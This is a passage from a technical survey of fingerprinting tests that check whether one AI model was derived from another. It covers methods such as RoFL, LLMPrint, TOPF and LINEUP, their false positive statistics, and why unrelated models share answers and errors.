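To test for descent, a tester must check whether the distance between two models' answers is small compared with the distances between unrelated models. On a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, Bruckner found a median distance of 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true identity claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. It could also miss descent, as with a Nemotron model that Nvidia built from Llama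 3.3, whose answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

### How many coincidences make a match?

Suppose a fingerprint has ten queries, and an independent model has a 2% chance of giving the expected response to each. The tester declares a match if the suspect gives at least two expected responses. If the queries are independent of each other,

Suppose a test uses ten inputs and counts two or more matching responses as evidence of copying. If an independently trained model has a 2% chance of matching on each input, independently of the others, the probability of no matches is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817, and the probability of exactly one is 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.167. The false positive rate is the probability of two or more matches, which is 1 − 0.817 − 0.167 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%.

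Declaring a match after a single expected response, as Tsai and colleagues do for RoFL, would raise the false positive rate to 18%.

Independence is the weak assumption, because the same model answers all ten queries. A tendency that produces one expected response, such as repeating the end of a strange prompt, may also produce others. The owner also usually finds all the queries with one search method and puts them in the same template.

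A beta-binomial model allows for this. It gives each independent model its own chance of matching, drawn from a beta distribution whose average is still 2%. Most models have almost no chance of matching, while a few have a much higher one. A correlation of 0.1 between queries corresponds to a beta distribution with parameters 0.18 and 8.82. The results for ten queries are then:

| Independent models with | Independent queries | Correlation of 0.1 |
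|---|---|---|
| No matches | 81.7% | 86.9% |
| One match | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| Two or more matches | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Three or more matches | 0.09% | 1.6% |

The average number of matches is 0.2 in both columns, but with correlation the matches are concentrated in fewer models. Once a model has matched one query, its chance of matching another is 11.8% (0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) instead of 2%. A tester who assumes independence would underestimate the false positive rate by a factor of almost three at a threshold of two matches and about 19 at a threshold of three, so the more matches there are, the more the tester would overstate the evidence.

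Adding queries helps less than one might expect. With a correlation of ρ, match rates over n queries vary among independent models as much as they would over

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent queries. At a correlation of 0.1, ten queries are worth about five independent ones, and 300 are worth fewer than ten.

### LLMPrint: one preference per prompt

Hu and colleagues measure how often unrelated models agree with the source, rather than assuming a chance rate. Their method, LLMPrint, records which of two words a model prefers after each of 300 prompts. This gives a string of 300 bits, where 1 means the model preferred the first word.

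The words come in pairs from the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", and each is a single token for the source model. Every prompt starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", followed by 20 tokens found by GCG, the search method that RoFL also uses. Let m be the first word's lead over the second in the source model's scores. One part of the search minimizes

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + 0.5 · |m|.

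This equals 1.81 at a lead of −1, 0.69 at 0, 0.81 at 1 and 1.55 at 3. The search therefore heavily penalizes a preference for the wrong word, but it also discourages a large lead for the right one. On its own, this part is smallest when the two words are tied, on the decision boundary between them. A second part penalizes prompts after which all other tokens together are more probable than the first word. It keeps the choice between the two words relevant and may also increase the first word's lead.

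RoFL, by contrast, is designed to make each response as certain as possible. LLMPrint counts agreements over all 300 prompts, so it can use narrower, more distinctive preferences and tolerate losing many of them to fine-tuning.

Comparing two words also matters. When Hu and colleagues used a single target word in their fingerprints, the test flagged 98.9% of the derived models but also 86.3% of the unrelated ones. A prompt that makes "dog" more likely in one model probably does so in others. It may make "cat" more likely too, so comparing the two words cancels some of the shared effect. The single-word result is also the closest available evidence on the risk of matching by keyword.

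If the suspect's service returns probabilities, the tester reads each preference directly. If it returns only text, the tester sends each prompt 100 times and counts which of the two words comes first more often, which takes 30,000 queries in total. The threshold for a match is the average agreement between the source and 13 unrelated models, none of which is in the test set, plus 1.64 standard deviations. This would give about 5% false positives if agreement followed a bell curve with that average and spread. Because the average and spread are estimated from only 13 models, the expected rate is about 7%.

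The researchers tested 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized models made from five source models. The table shows the true positive rates.

| Source model | Fine-tuned, with probabilities | Quantized, with probabilities | Fine-tuned, text only | Quantized, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.6% | 87.5% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 90.3% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.8% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 81.2% |
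| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.1% | 95.2% | 96.1% | 88.9% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 96.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

LLMPrint's false positive rate was at most 0.6% with probabilities and 1.5% with text alone. It also detected 64 of 70 merges of Llama 3 8B made by other people. Restricting the word pairs to single tokens shared by the Llama and Mistral vocabularies hardly changed the results, so LLMPrint was not just recognizing a tokenizer.

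The false positive rates rest on less evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. For each source model, the unrelated suspects were all variants of the other four. Llama 3 8B was compared with 373 fine-tuned models, but variants of the same model tend to give the same answers, so this is much closer to four independent tests than to 373.

The bit strings also show why a tester should measure chance agreement. Unrelated models agreed with the source on about 14% of prompts on average, and derived models on about 60%. Choosing between the two words at random would give 50% agreement, and it is unclear why the unrelated models agreed so much less often. If the 13 calibration models had the same average and spread as these unrelated models, the threshold would be about 27%. A suspect with 40% agreement would then count as a copy, even though its agreement was below the rate expected from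 random choice.

If the 300 prompts were independent, an average agreement of 14% would give a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points among unrelated models. The observed standard deviation was 7.5 points, which supports the earlier point about correlation.

The text-only test could produce false positives because of how it handles ties. If none of the 100 replies begins with either of the two words, the count is zero to zero, and the rule records a preference for the first of the two. The search is meant to give the source model that same preference, so a suspect that began every reply with "Sure" would agree with the source wherever the search had succeeded. Nothing in the results shows that this happened, but a tester could easily exclude such ties. Using 200 replies per prompt instead of 100 did not make the test safer, and in one experiment the false positive rate rose to 9.3%.

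Hu and colleagues attribute most missed copies to damage from later training. This explanation fits Mistral, where the missed fine-tuned models had lost about 20 percentage points on the MMLU exam. It fits less well for DeepSeek's model, where the largest loss on any of three benchmarks averaged only 5 to 6 points. Someone who knew the prompts and word pairs could also deliberately train every copy to escape detection, but when attackers knew only the general method, the test still caught 96.7% of the copies.

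### Closer to the source than to other models

LLMPrint applies the same threshold to every suspect. Its 13 calibration models include GPT-2 and other small, older models. If newer models respond more alike, an independent one could exceed a threshold that the older ones rarely reached. A relative test reduces this problem by comparing the suspect's similarity to the source with its similarity to other models. Behavior that all of them share raises every score, so it has little effect on the comparison.

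Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible source and a set of control models, then count how often the first token of each model's reply matches the suspect's. They conclude that the suspect descends from the source only if the source matches it significantly more often than every control does. They argue that no fixed percentage of matches would work as a threshold, because agreement depends on how heavily someone has altered the model and for what task.

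In the main experiments, which covered more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the reported relationships were real, and the test found 80% to 90% of the real ones. The results depended heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the relationships reported in the more varied of the two collections were real. If the source is a programming model and all the controls are general-purpose models, another programming model can look like the source's descendant because both specialize in code.

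Sending more prompts can also create false positives. Suppose the suspect agrees with the source on 30% of prompts and with the only control on 28%. With 500 prompts, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24), but with 3,000 it is significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.044). The larger sample shows that the source is slightly closer to the suspect than the control is, but similar training data could explain that. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* tests significance by shuffling distances among candidate models, but its null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally close. Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't show that the closest candidate is an ancestor.

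*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Token-Level Probability Fingerprinting (TOPF), which makes a relative comparison using probabilities even when the suspect returns only text. It uses probabilities because sampled replies vary too much to compare directly. TOPF sends the suspect 20 ordinary questions on subjects such as mathematics and programming. The source model and three public reference models each calculate the probability of every token in the suspect's replies. A small neural network then converts these four sequences of probabilities into a list of numbers. It was trained on replies from the source and reference models to produce similar lists for replies from the same model.

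The tester averages the lists for the 20 replies and measures their cosine similarity to the typical list for each model. If s₀ is the similarity to the source and s₁ to s₃ are the similarities to the references, the score is

s₀ · exp(κs₀) / ( exp(κs₀) + exp(κs₁) + exp(κs₂) + exp(κs₃) ),

where κ controls how strongly the score favors the closest model. Take κ = 10 and two invented suspects, both with a similarity of 0.8 to the source. The first has similarities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 to the references and scores 0.77. The second has similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 and scores 0.29, because it resembles every model in the comparison. A fixed threshold on similarity to the source would treat the two suspects alike.

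Yang and colleagues compared TOPF with a simpler test that uses only the perplexity of the suspect's replies under the source model. They used three source models that write out their reasoning before answering. The detection columns give the true positive rate at a 3% false positive rate.

| Source model | Perplexity AUC | Perplexity detection | TOPF AUC | TOPF detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.965 | 72.2% | 0.946 | 92.6% |
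| Qwen3-8B | 0.957 | 63.0% | 0.961 | 88.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.899 | 70.6% | 0.987 | 90.2% |

The advantage is clearest at a low false positive rate, which matters most when accusing someone of copying a model. But TOPF also has a trained network that the perplexity test lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the reference models. Results were less consistent on conventional chat models. TOPF detected every derivative of Qwen2.5-7B at a 3% false positive rate, but only 54.2% of the derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B, where TRAP detected 73.7%.

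Yang and colleagues also measured the relative effect without the network. They took the average probability that the source, DeepSeek's Llama-based model, gave to each suspect's tokens and subtracted the highest average that any reference model gave them. The difference was 0.126 for the source's own replies, 0.108 for a quantized copy, 0.063 for fine-tuned copies and −0.045 for independent models. For a merged model it was −0.033, so a reference model gave its tokens a higher average probability than the source did. TOPF missed this model too, usually ranking independent models above it.

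TOPF still needs a threshold for its final score. Yang and colleagues set it halfway between the average scores of known derived and independent models. This gave accuracies of 82% to 96%, but it doesn't guarantee any particular false positive rate.

Relative tests also always produce a closest model, even when the true ancestor is missing from the comparison. Wu and colleagues ranked possible bases for five DeepSeek models built on Qwen or Llama. The true base came first once and second four times. When they removed it from the candidates, another model from the same developer came first in all five cases. They therefore give typical ranges of similarity for different relationships, but no threshold for judging a single pair.

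### Asking both models under the same conditions

All these comparisons assume that differences in responses come from the models, but the way a model is run can also change its responses. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to offer the same model. In ten pairs, the providers' responses differed more than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Possible explanations include quantization, updated weights and a different model under the same name.

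The conversation so far can have an even larger effect. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) considers customers who buy access to a model through a reseller and want to check that they are getting it. One common test is to ask the model for random numbers and compare its answers with ones collected earlier from the genuine model in new conversations. Tian put such questions to nine genuine models after four turns of conversation. With a threshold meant to reject about 5% of genuine sessions, the test rejected 28% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 100% for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's most common digit had changed from 3 (94% of answers in new conversations) to 7 (77% in the longer ones). A version of Gao and colleagues' test rejected each of the nine genuine models in 55% to 100% of trials.

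This error is the opposite of a false accusation of copying. The reseller test starts from the assumption that the two models are the same, so a false positive means mistaking one model for two. In a copying test, which starts from the assumption that they are independent, a false positive means calling two independent models related. The changes that Tian found would lower a real copy's match rate in such a test and help it escape detection.

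Tian's remedy, LINEUP, sends the official model the same conversation that produced the reseller's reply. The tester collects four official replies and scores all five by how much they resemble the claimed model's usual writing. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. The tester calculates

u = (number of official replies with a lower score + a random number between 0 and 1) / 5.

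For an honest reseller, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, whatever the scoring method. A small u means the reply looks less like the claimed model than the official replies do. One turn provides little evidence, since even if the reseller's reply always ranked last, u would be below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. The tester therefore combines several turns by adding up their values of −2 log u. Four turns with u = 0.1 give a total of 18.4, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 15.5 even though none would be significant alone.

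In tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, LINEUP wrongly rejected 5.6% of honest sessions after four turns and detected 81% of the sessions in which another model had taken over. Timing also affected the results. In an earlier run, Tian collected the official replies two to four days later, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions.

LINEUP can't be used unchanged to detect derived models, because a fine-tuned copy isn't expected to answer exactly like its source. The tester should still follow its principle of giving the source and the suspect the same history, system prompt and sampling settings at about the same time. This is often only partly possible, because the operator of a suspect service may add a hidden system prompt.

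Conversation history can also make different models look alike. When DeepSeek's model took over a conversation that Claude Sonnet had started, it imitated Claude's style, and a text classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72%. If a tester begins the conversation with replies written by the source model, an independently trained suspect model may imitate them and appear related.

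## Why do unrelated models sometimes give the same answer?

Unrelated models may give the same answer because they learned from the same data, use the same tokenizer, or learned similar features and respond to the same artificial patterns. They may also fall back on the same default when an input is unfamiliar, or be prone to the same wrong answer. These causes come from training, so they are harder to avoid than a suspect model imitating the source model's replies within a conversation, which a tester can prevent by starting a new one.

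### Falling back on a default

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs became less like the training data, the outputs of many networks moved toward a constant. This constant was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. The finding runs against the case for using strange inputs, which assumes that models diverge where the training data gives no guidance.

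The best guess is the one that gives the lowest average training loss. If L(f, y) is the penalty for predicting f when the right answer is y, the constant is the value of f that minimizes

( L(f, y₁) + L(f, y₂) + … + L(f, yₙ) ) / n

over the n training answers. For an ordinary classifier, this is a list of how often each label occurs in the training data. For a network that predicts a number and trains on squared error, it is the average of the training answers.

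Five of the eight datasets in the experiments contained photographs of objects or animals, and the other three contained images of skin lesions, faces labeled by age, and Amazon reviews. The researchers tested the networks on altered or unfamiliar versions of the same material, such as blurred faces, sketches of ImageNet objects, skin images from other countries, and reviews by other customers. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could separate the two, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the constant.

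Kang and colleagues explain this by how networks process inputs. Each layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by its weights and adds numbers called biases. Training adapts the weights to the few directions in which familiar inputs vary. An unfamiliar input produces numbers that lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication shrinks them. After several layers, little of the signal remains, and the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. When the researchers calculated the output from the biases alone, starting at a late layer, it closely matched the best constant guess.

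Suppose two classifiers were trained independently on pictures that were 70% cats and 30% dogs. The biases give "cat" a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A clear photograph of a dog might add 5 for "dog", which outweighs the biases. In one network, random noise might add only 0.2 for "dog", which lowers the lead for "cat" to 0.65. In the other, it might add 0.1 for "cat", which raises the lead to 0.95. The two networks would then give "cat" probabilities of 66% and 72%, so both would classify the noise as a cat.

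Plain noise may therefore be a poor fingerprint when two models were trained on data with the same label frequencies. This is an inference, since Kang and colleagues did not compare copies with independent models. If every label were equally common, as in CIFAR-10, the biases would favor no label, so the weak remaining signal would decide the answer. Independent models might then disagree, but a little fine-tuning could also change a copy's answer. Comparing probabilities would not help much, because every model would give each label about the same probability.

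Adversarial images are one exception to this pattern. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The altered images were less like the training data than ordinary digits, yet the outputs moved further from the constant. The signal inside the network was also stronger, possibly because the method had aligned the images with the network's weights. The same could happen with the optimized images in *DeepCore*, which received extreme scores. A fingerprint designer who wants to avoid the default response therefore has reason to search for inputs instead of drawing them at random.

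Another exception was a kind of speckled noise on the face images. It led the network to predict higher ages, perhaps because the rough texture looked like wrinkles. If so, even noise can resemble a feature that a network has learned to detect.

The two curves in the earlier example also behaved differently, moving further apart as x increased. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) claims such divergence only for networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalization layers, which keep internal values within a range. A classifier's probabilities can't grow without limit because they must add up to one.

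Two models that learned from similar text could give the same answer by falling back on the same common tokens when they are uncertain. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that the less certain a model was, the closer its next-token probabilities were to how often each token occurs in a body of text. The paper also identified individual neurons that push the output toward or away from these frequencies. It did not test whether different models fall back on the same tokens when given gibberish.

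Fine-tuning can replace this default with another. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to questions about material unfamiliar to the model were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On new questions about unfamiliar material, the first model spread its probability over all four letters and the second divided it between B and C.

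They also trained models with rewards, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when the penalty for declining to answer was 3 points, but increasingly declined when there was no penalty.

These questions had unfamiliar content but the usual form, unlike a prompt made of random tokens. The experiments still suggest how two unrelated chatbots could give the same reply to a strange prompt. If both companies reward "I don't understand" over a bad guess, both chatbots may say it. A copy fine-tuned with different rewards may stop saying it, so a test that relies on this reply could both produce a false match and miss a real copy.

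### The same data and the same tokenizer

Unrelated models can also give the same answer to a random-looking input because both saw it in training. For example, the SHA-256 checksum of an empty file is a string of 64 characters that starts with "e3b0c442". It would be almost impossible to predict for a model that had never seen it, but programmers have posted it on so many web pages that independent models are likely to complete it identically. High perplexity over the first few characters doesn't show that the string is new to a model, because the model may need those characters before it can predict the rest.

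Shared training data can also make independent models agree on ordinary prompts. This happened with the Pythia models, and it may explain why several OpenAI models wrote the same Java file from an empty prompt.

Two models with the same tokenizer split a strange string into the same pieces, which is why GPT-J and Phi-2 share glitch tokens. They also have the same list of possible next tokens, so similar training text gives them similar token frequencies.

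The effects of training data and tokenizers are hard to separate because developers often reuse both. Measuring the tokenizer's effect alone would require comparing replies from models that share a tokenizer but were trained on different text.

### The same attractive mistake

Shared wrong answers seem like good evidence of copying because there are usually many ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models make the same mistake. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and includes only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

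| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random choice | Pairs above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% | 100% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% | 97.5% |

The expected rates differ because the questions have different numbers of options. A Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options.

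Unrelated models can agree more often than random choice would predict, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. Suppose the three wrong options attract 80%, 10% and 10% of the models that err. Two unrelated models that both err would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. Tempting options alone can therefore produce an agreement rate of 60%.

Better models agreed more often on their mistakes. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the Helm data. It predicted that two AI models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, rising to about 74% if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a company added only about 2 percentage points on Helm, but about 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where sharing an architecture added about 8. Many open models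 with the same architecture are fine-tuned from the same base, so part of the architecture effect may come from inherited weights.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. The rate is higher than the 97% for two Llama models from Meta, one of which was based on the other's predecessor or a close relative. An undisclosed connection seems more likely than coincidence because the rate is so far above the average, but the answers alone can't show what the connection was.

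Newer models also share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 questions with four options each. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This may be the share that chose the most popular wrong option, which is higher than the rate of agreement between pairs. If 87% chose one wrong option and the other 13% chose another, two of these models picked at random would agree about 77% of the time.

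Some of these shared mistakes came from the questions themselves, which any model might get wrong in the same way. Models tended to choose a concrete answer over options such as "none of the above". A few questions referred to a document the models had not received or to a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one had a contradictory answer option.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the groups reflected the models' ability more than which company made them. But this comparison included correct answers, and accurate models necessarily agree on those.

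A fairer baseline takes into account how tempting each mistake is. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 models to estimate how often the two should make the same mistake by chance. They then calculated

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

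If two models give the same wrong answer in 30% of the cases where at least one of them is wrong, and the rate expected from other models' answers is 20%, κ is (0.3 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.13. A κ of zero means that the two models share no more mistakes than expected. A tester could apply the same approach to a fingerprint by checking how often other models give the source model's unusual answer.

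Tieman and Markou found that κ tended to be lower for models that wrote differently from each other. They compared the models' replies to open-ended prompts by how well a file-compression program could shrink them together, which depends on how the text is organized as well as what it contains. After they accounted for accuracy and meaning, this difference in writing had an average correlation of −0.22 with κ. Their intuition is that models have become alike through similar training data, architectures and methods, and possibly through distillation. If distillation is part of the cause, some of the "unrelated" models in fingerprint experiments may not be fully independent.

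All of these figures come from ordinary exam questions, so they apply to rare inputs only by analogy. A reply to gibberish can take far more forms than a choice among four letters, which should make accidental agreement less common. But a meaningless prompt gives a model little to work with, which may leave it with only a few habitual replies and make agreement more likely.

### Calculating how often two models err together

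Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to separate coincidence from a shared tendency to fail. They consider statements that are false and count how often both models accept the same one. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

probability that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) ) · √( p₂(1 − p₂) ).

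The first term is the rate expected if the errors are independent, and the second is the excess due to correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3, the first term is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the second is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 0.0196. The models therefore err together on about 2.5% of the statements, almost five times the 0.5% expected from independent errors. When the second model errs, the first also errs 49% of the time instead of 10%.

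Two models that both wrongly accept a statement give the same answer, but two models that both get a four-option question wrong may choose different options. If they agree on 60% of their joint errors, as on Helm, they give identical wrong answers to about 1.5% of all questions. If their errors were independent and each chose a wrong option at random, they would do so on 0.17% of questions. A tester who made both assumptions would underestimate accidental matches by a factor of about nine.

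Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of roughly this size among 15 open models from five families. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal values. With one kind of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. With another, it was 0.42 and 0.35. Verdicts taken from the models' own answers had an average correlation of 0.25. Choosing models from different families barely reduced the number of shared errors, because the models erred often enough for the first term to be large. The second term matters more when errors are rarer, and it accounts for about 80% of the joint errors in the example above.

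The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the correlation between the two models' errors in the bamboo-slip test. If the set held exactly 1,000 images, Llama3-V misread 23.6% and MiniCPM 19.4%. If their errors were independent, both models would have misread about 46 of the same images, but they both misread 182. That gives a correlation of 0.81, close to the maximum of 0.88 that these error rates allow and about twice the highest family average that Gorbett and colleagues found. Some of the correlation could come from damaged or ambiguous characters that any reader would find difficult. To estimate how much, the MiniCPM team would have needed an independent model that could read the script.

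### Patterns that fool several networks

Optimized inputs can avoid the default response, but they may also exploit features that many networks have learned. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that people can't recognize but that a classifier labels with high confidence. Their program generated abstract patterns, changed them at random and kept whichever got the highest score for each label. The results often contained a distinctive detail of the object without its overall shape. An image labeled as a baseball had red stitching on a white background, and one labeled as a starfish combined orange with the blue of water.

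The researchers then showed images made for one network to another. The comparisons used ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Networks compared | Images given the same label | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same architecture, different random start | 64.4% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, different architectures | 17.3% and 20.7% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, same architecture, different random start | 46.0% | 10% |

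None of these networks inherited weights from another, but the networks in each comparison learned from the same images. The high rates of agreement are therefore good evidence that shared training data can make networks agree even on inputs unlike anything in the data. Agreement is lower between different architectures, so data is only part of the explanation. Without a comparison between networks trained on different images, we can't tell how much of the remaining agreement comes from the particular dataset and how much from features that any network would learn for the same task.

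These rates are much higher than IPGuard's, whose queries got matching answers from independent CIFAR-10 models at most 9% of the time. The studies used different datasets, but they also made their images differently. IPGuard stops a short distance past the source model's decision boundary, while Nguyen and colleagues kept raising the score. If one network gives a pattern a high score as a baseball, another network is more likely to classify it as a baseball too.

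The two ImageNet networks differed more in confidence than in their labels. When both gave an image the same label, the one the image was made for was more confident 96.6% of the time. Both gave the same label with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images. A test that compares confidence scores could therefore avoid some false matches, though fine-tuning may also lower a copy's confidence, as it did for *DeepCore*'s images.

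Other artificial images are much more specific to one network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same internal values as a natural image at a chosen layer. They call the result a model metamer. Every later layer then also responds as it would to the natural image, so a metamer made from a picture of an elephant gets the label "elephant", even if it looks like noise to a person.

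When the researchers matched late layers of a standard image classifier, other networks generally failed to recognize the metamers, probably because each network ignores different details. The search preserves only what the first network uses at that layer and leaves everything else as noise, which may disrupt recognition in a network that relies on other details. Nguyen and colleagues instead searched for any pattern that suggested a label, so they were more likely to find features that several networks use.

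Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for other networks to recognize, which suggests that this training removes some of a network's peculiarities. It might therefore also make a distinctive fingerprint harder to create. Metamers also transferred better between speech-recognition networks than between standard image classifiers, perhaps because all the speech networks began with the same fixed stage modeled on the human ear. Models that share a tokenizer also share a fixed first stage, although a tokenizer works very differently.

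Metamers from late layers look promising as fingerprint queries because independent networks rarely recognize them. But Feather and colleagues were comparing networks with human perception and did not test fine-tuned copies. A derived model might also stop recognizing its source's metamers if fine-tuning changes which details the model ignores.

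## How often do fingerprint tests flag unrelated models?

Published false positive rates range from zero to more than 50%, and they depend heavily on which independent models the researchers tested. A rate of zero may be based on only a handful of models.

### Five models without a match

Tsai and colleagues tried RoFL's fingerprints for Llama 2 7B on five models they count as unrelated: Mistral 7B v0.3, Falcon 7B, MPT-7B, Guanaco-7B and a chat model built on Pythia-12B. None gave any of the expected responses. On ten ProFLingo-style queries, Mistral and the Pythia model each gave one expected answer, and the other three gave none.

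The paper counts these two single matches as failures of ProFLingo. But every derived model in the same test gave at least two of the ten expected answers, so a tester who required two matches would have classified all 14 models correctly with ProFLingo as well. The tester would have to set that threshold before seeing the results. Still, the comparison is little evidence that RoFL leads to fewer false accusations.

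Five clean results are also compatible with a high error rate. If a test flags a share f of all independent models, five randomly chosen ones will all pass with probability (1 − f)⁵. This falls to 5% when f is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. Any lower false positive rate would produce five clean results more than 5% of the time, so the experiment can't rule it out at the usual 95% confidence. The same calculation gives the limit for other numbers of models:

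| Independent models tested, none flagged | Highest false positive rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Counting prompts instead of models doesn't improve the limit. If each of the five models answered ten prompts, there were 50 answers without a match, which limits the chance of a match on any one prompt to 5.8%. But RoFL needs only one match to identify a copy. With ten prompts at 5.8% each, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.942¹⁰, or 45% again.

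The calculation assumes that the five models are a random sample of those an owner might accuse. Owners are more likely to suspect models that resemble their own, and only Guanaco-7B closely resembles Llama 2. It is a fine-tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA model, which has the same developer and tokenizer as Llama 2. The other four come from other developers and use other tokenizers, so the sample includes only one hard case. Llama 2 13B would have been a better control, since Meta trained it with the same tokenizer and data as the 7B model. Tsai and colleagues made fingerprints for Llama 2 13B, but it is not among the five.

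### An estimate of two in 10³⁰

The RoFL paper also contains a theoretical estimate. It puts the probability that a randomly invented response equals a model's true response at 1.95 in 10³⁰. The response is nine tokens long, and the calculation allows 2,000 equally likely values for each token:

(1/2,000)⁹ = 1 / (5.12 × 10²⁹) ≈ 1.95 × 10⁻³⁰.

Tsai and colleagues calculated this for a forger who guesses at random, and they say it holds if responses are "sufficiently random". The number 2,000 comes from how RoFL chooses the prompt, not the response. The source model generates the response by greedy decoding from its whole vocabulary. An independent language model doesn't guess at random. If it also decodes greedily, it picks its most likely token each time, and the two models may assign similar probabilities to tokens.

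A better calculation would start from q, the probability that an independent model chooses the same next token as the source, given that the two have agreed so far. If q is the same at every step, the whole nine-token response matches with probability q⁹, which is 0.2% for q = 0.5, 13% for q = 0.8 and 39% for q = 0.9. A response that repeats part of the prompt or falls into a loop could have a high q after the first few tokens. The length of the response doesn't determine q, so it has to be measured on independent models.

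An average over all models can also mislead. If one independent model in 100 has a quirk that makes it give the expected response, the false positive rate is at least 1%, however unlikely the response is for the other 99.

The paper's other estimate of this kind has failed a practical test. It gives a copier a 4.68 in 10¹⁰²⁷ chance of erasing all ten fingerprints by retraining on 1,000 random prompt-response pairs, assuming that training removes a fingerprint only if the training data include its exact prompt. But in five of the nine public derivatives of Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning erased every fingerprint found with the source model alone, and the fine-tuning data almost certainly included none of the prompts.

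Tsai and colleagues also checked whether different models assign low probability to the same tokens. They listed the 2,000 least likely tokens for each of three models and, for each pair, divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.0021 for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B (about eight shared tokens), 0.0024 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B (about ten), and 0.4312 for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B (about 1,205). The paper describes the similarity between lineages as "extremely small", which is true of only the first two pairs. Two random lists of 2,000 tokens from the same 32,000-token vocabulary would share about 125.

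The tokenizers probably explain this. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B have vocabularies of similar size and construction, while Llama 3's is four times as large. A prompt made of Llama 2's least likely tokens is therefore probably unusual for Mistral too. Mistral may still reply differently, as v0.3 did, so evidence that a fingerprint is unique has to come from the replies, not from the rarity of the prompt.

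### 149 instances from seven families

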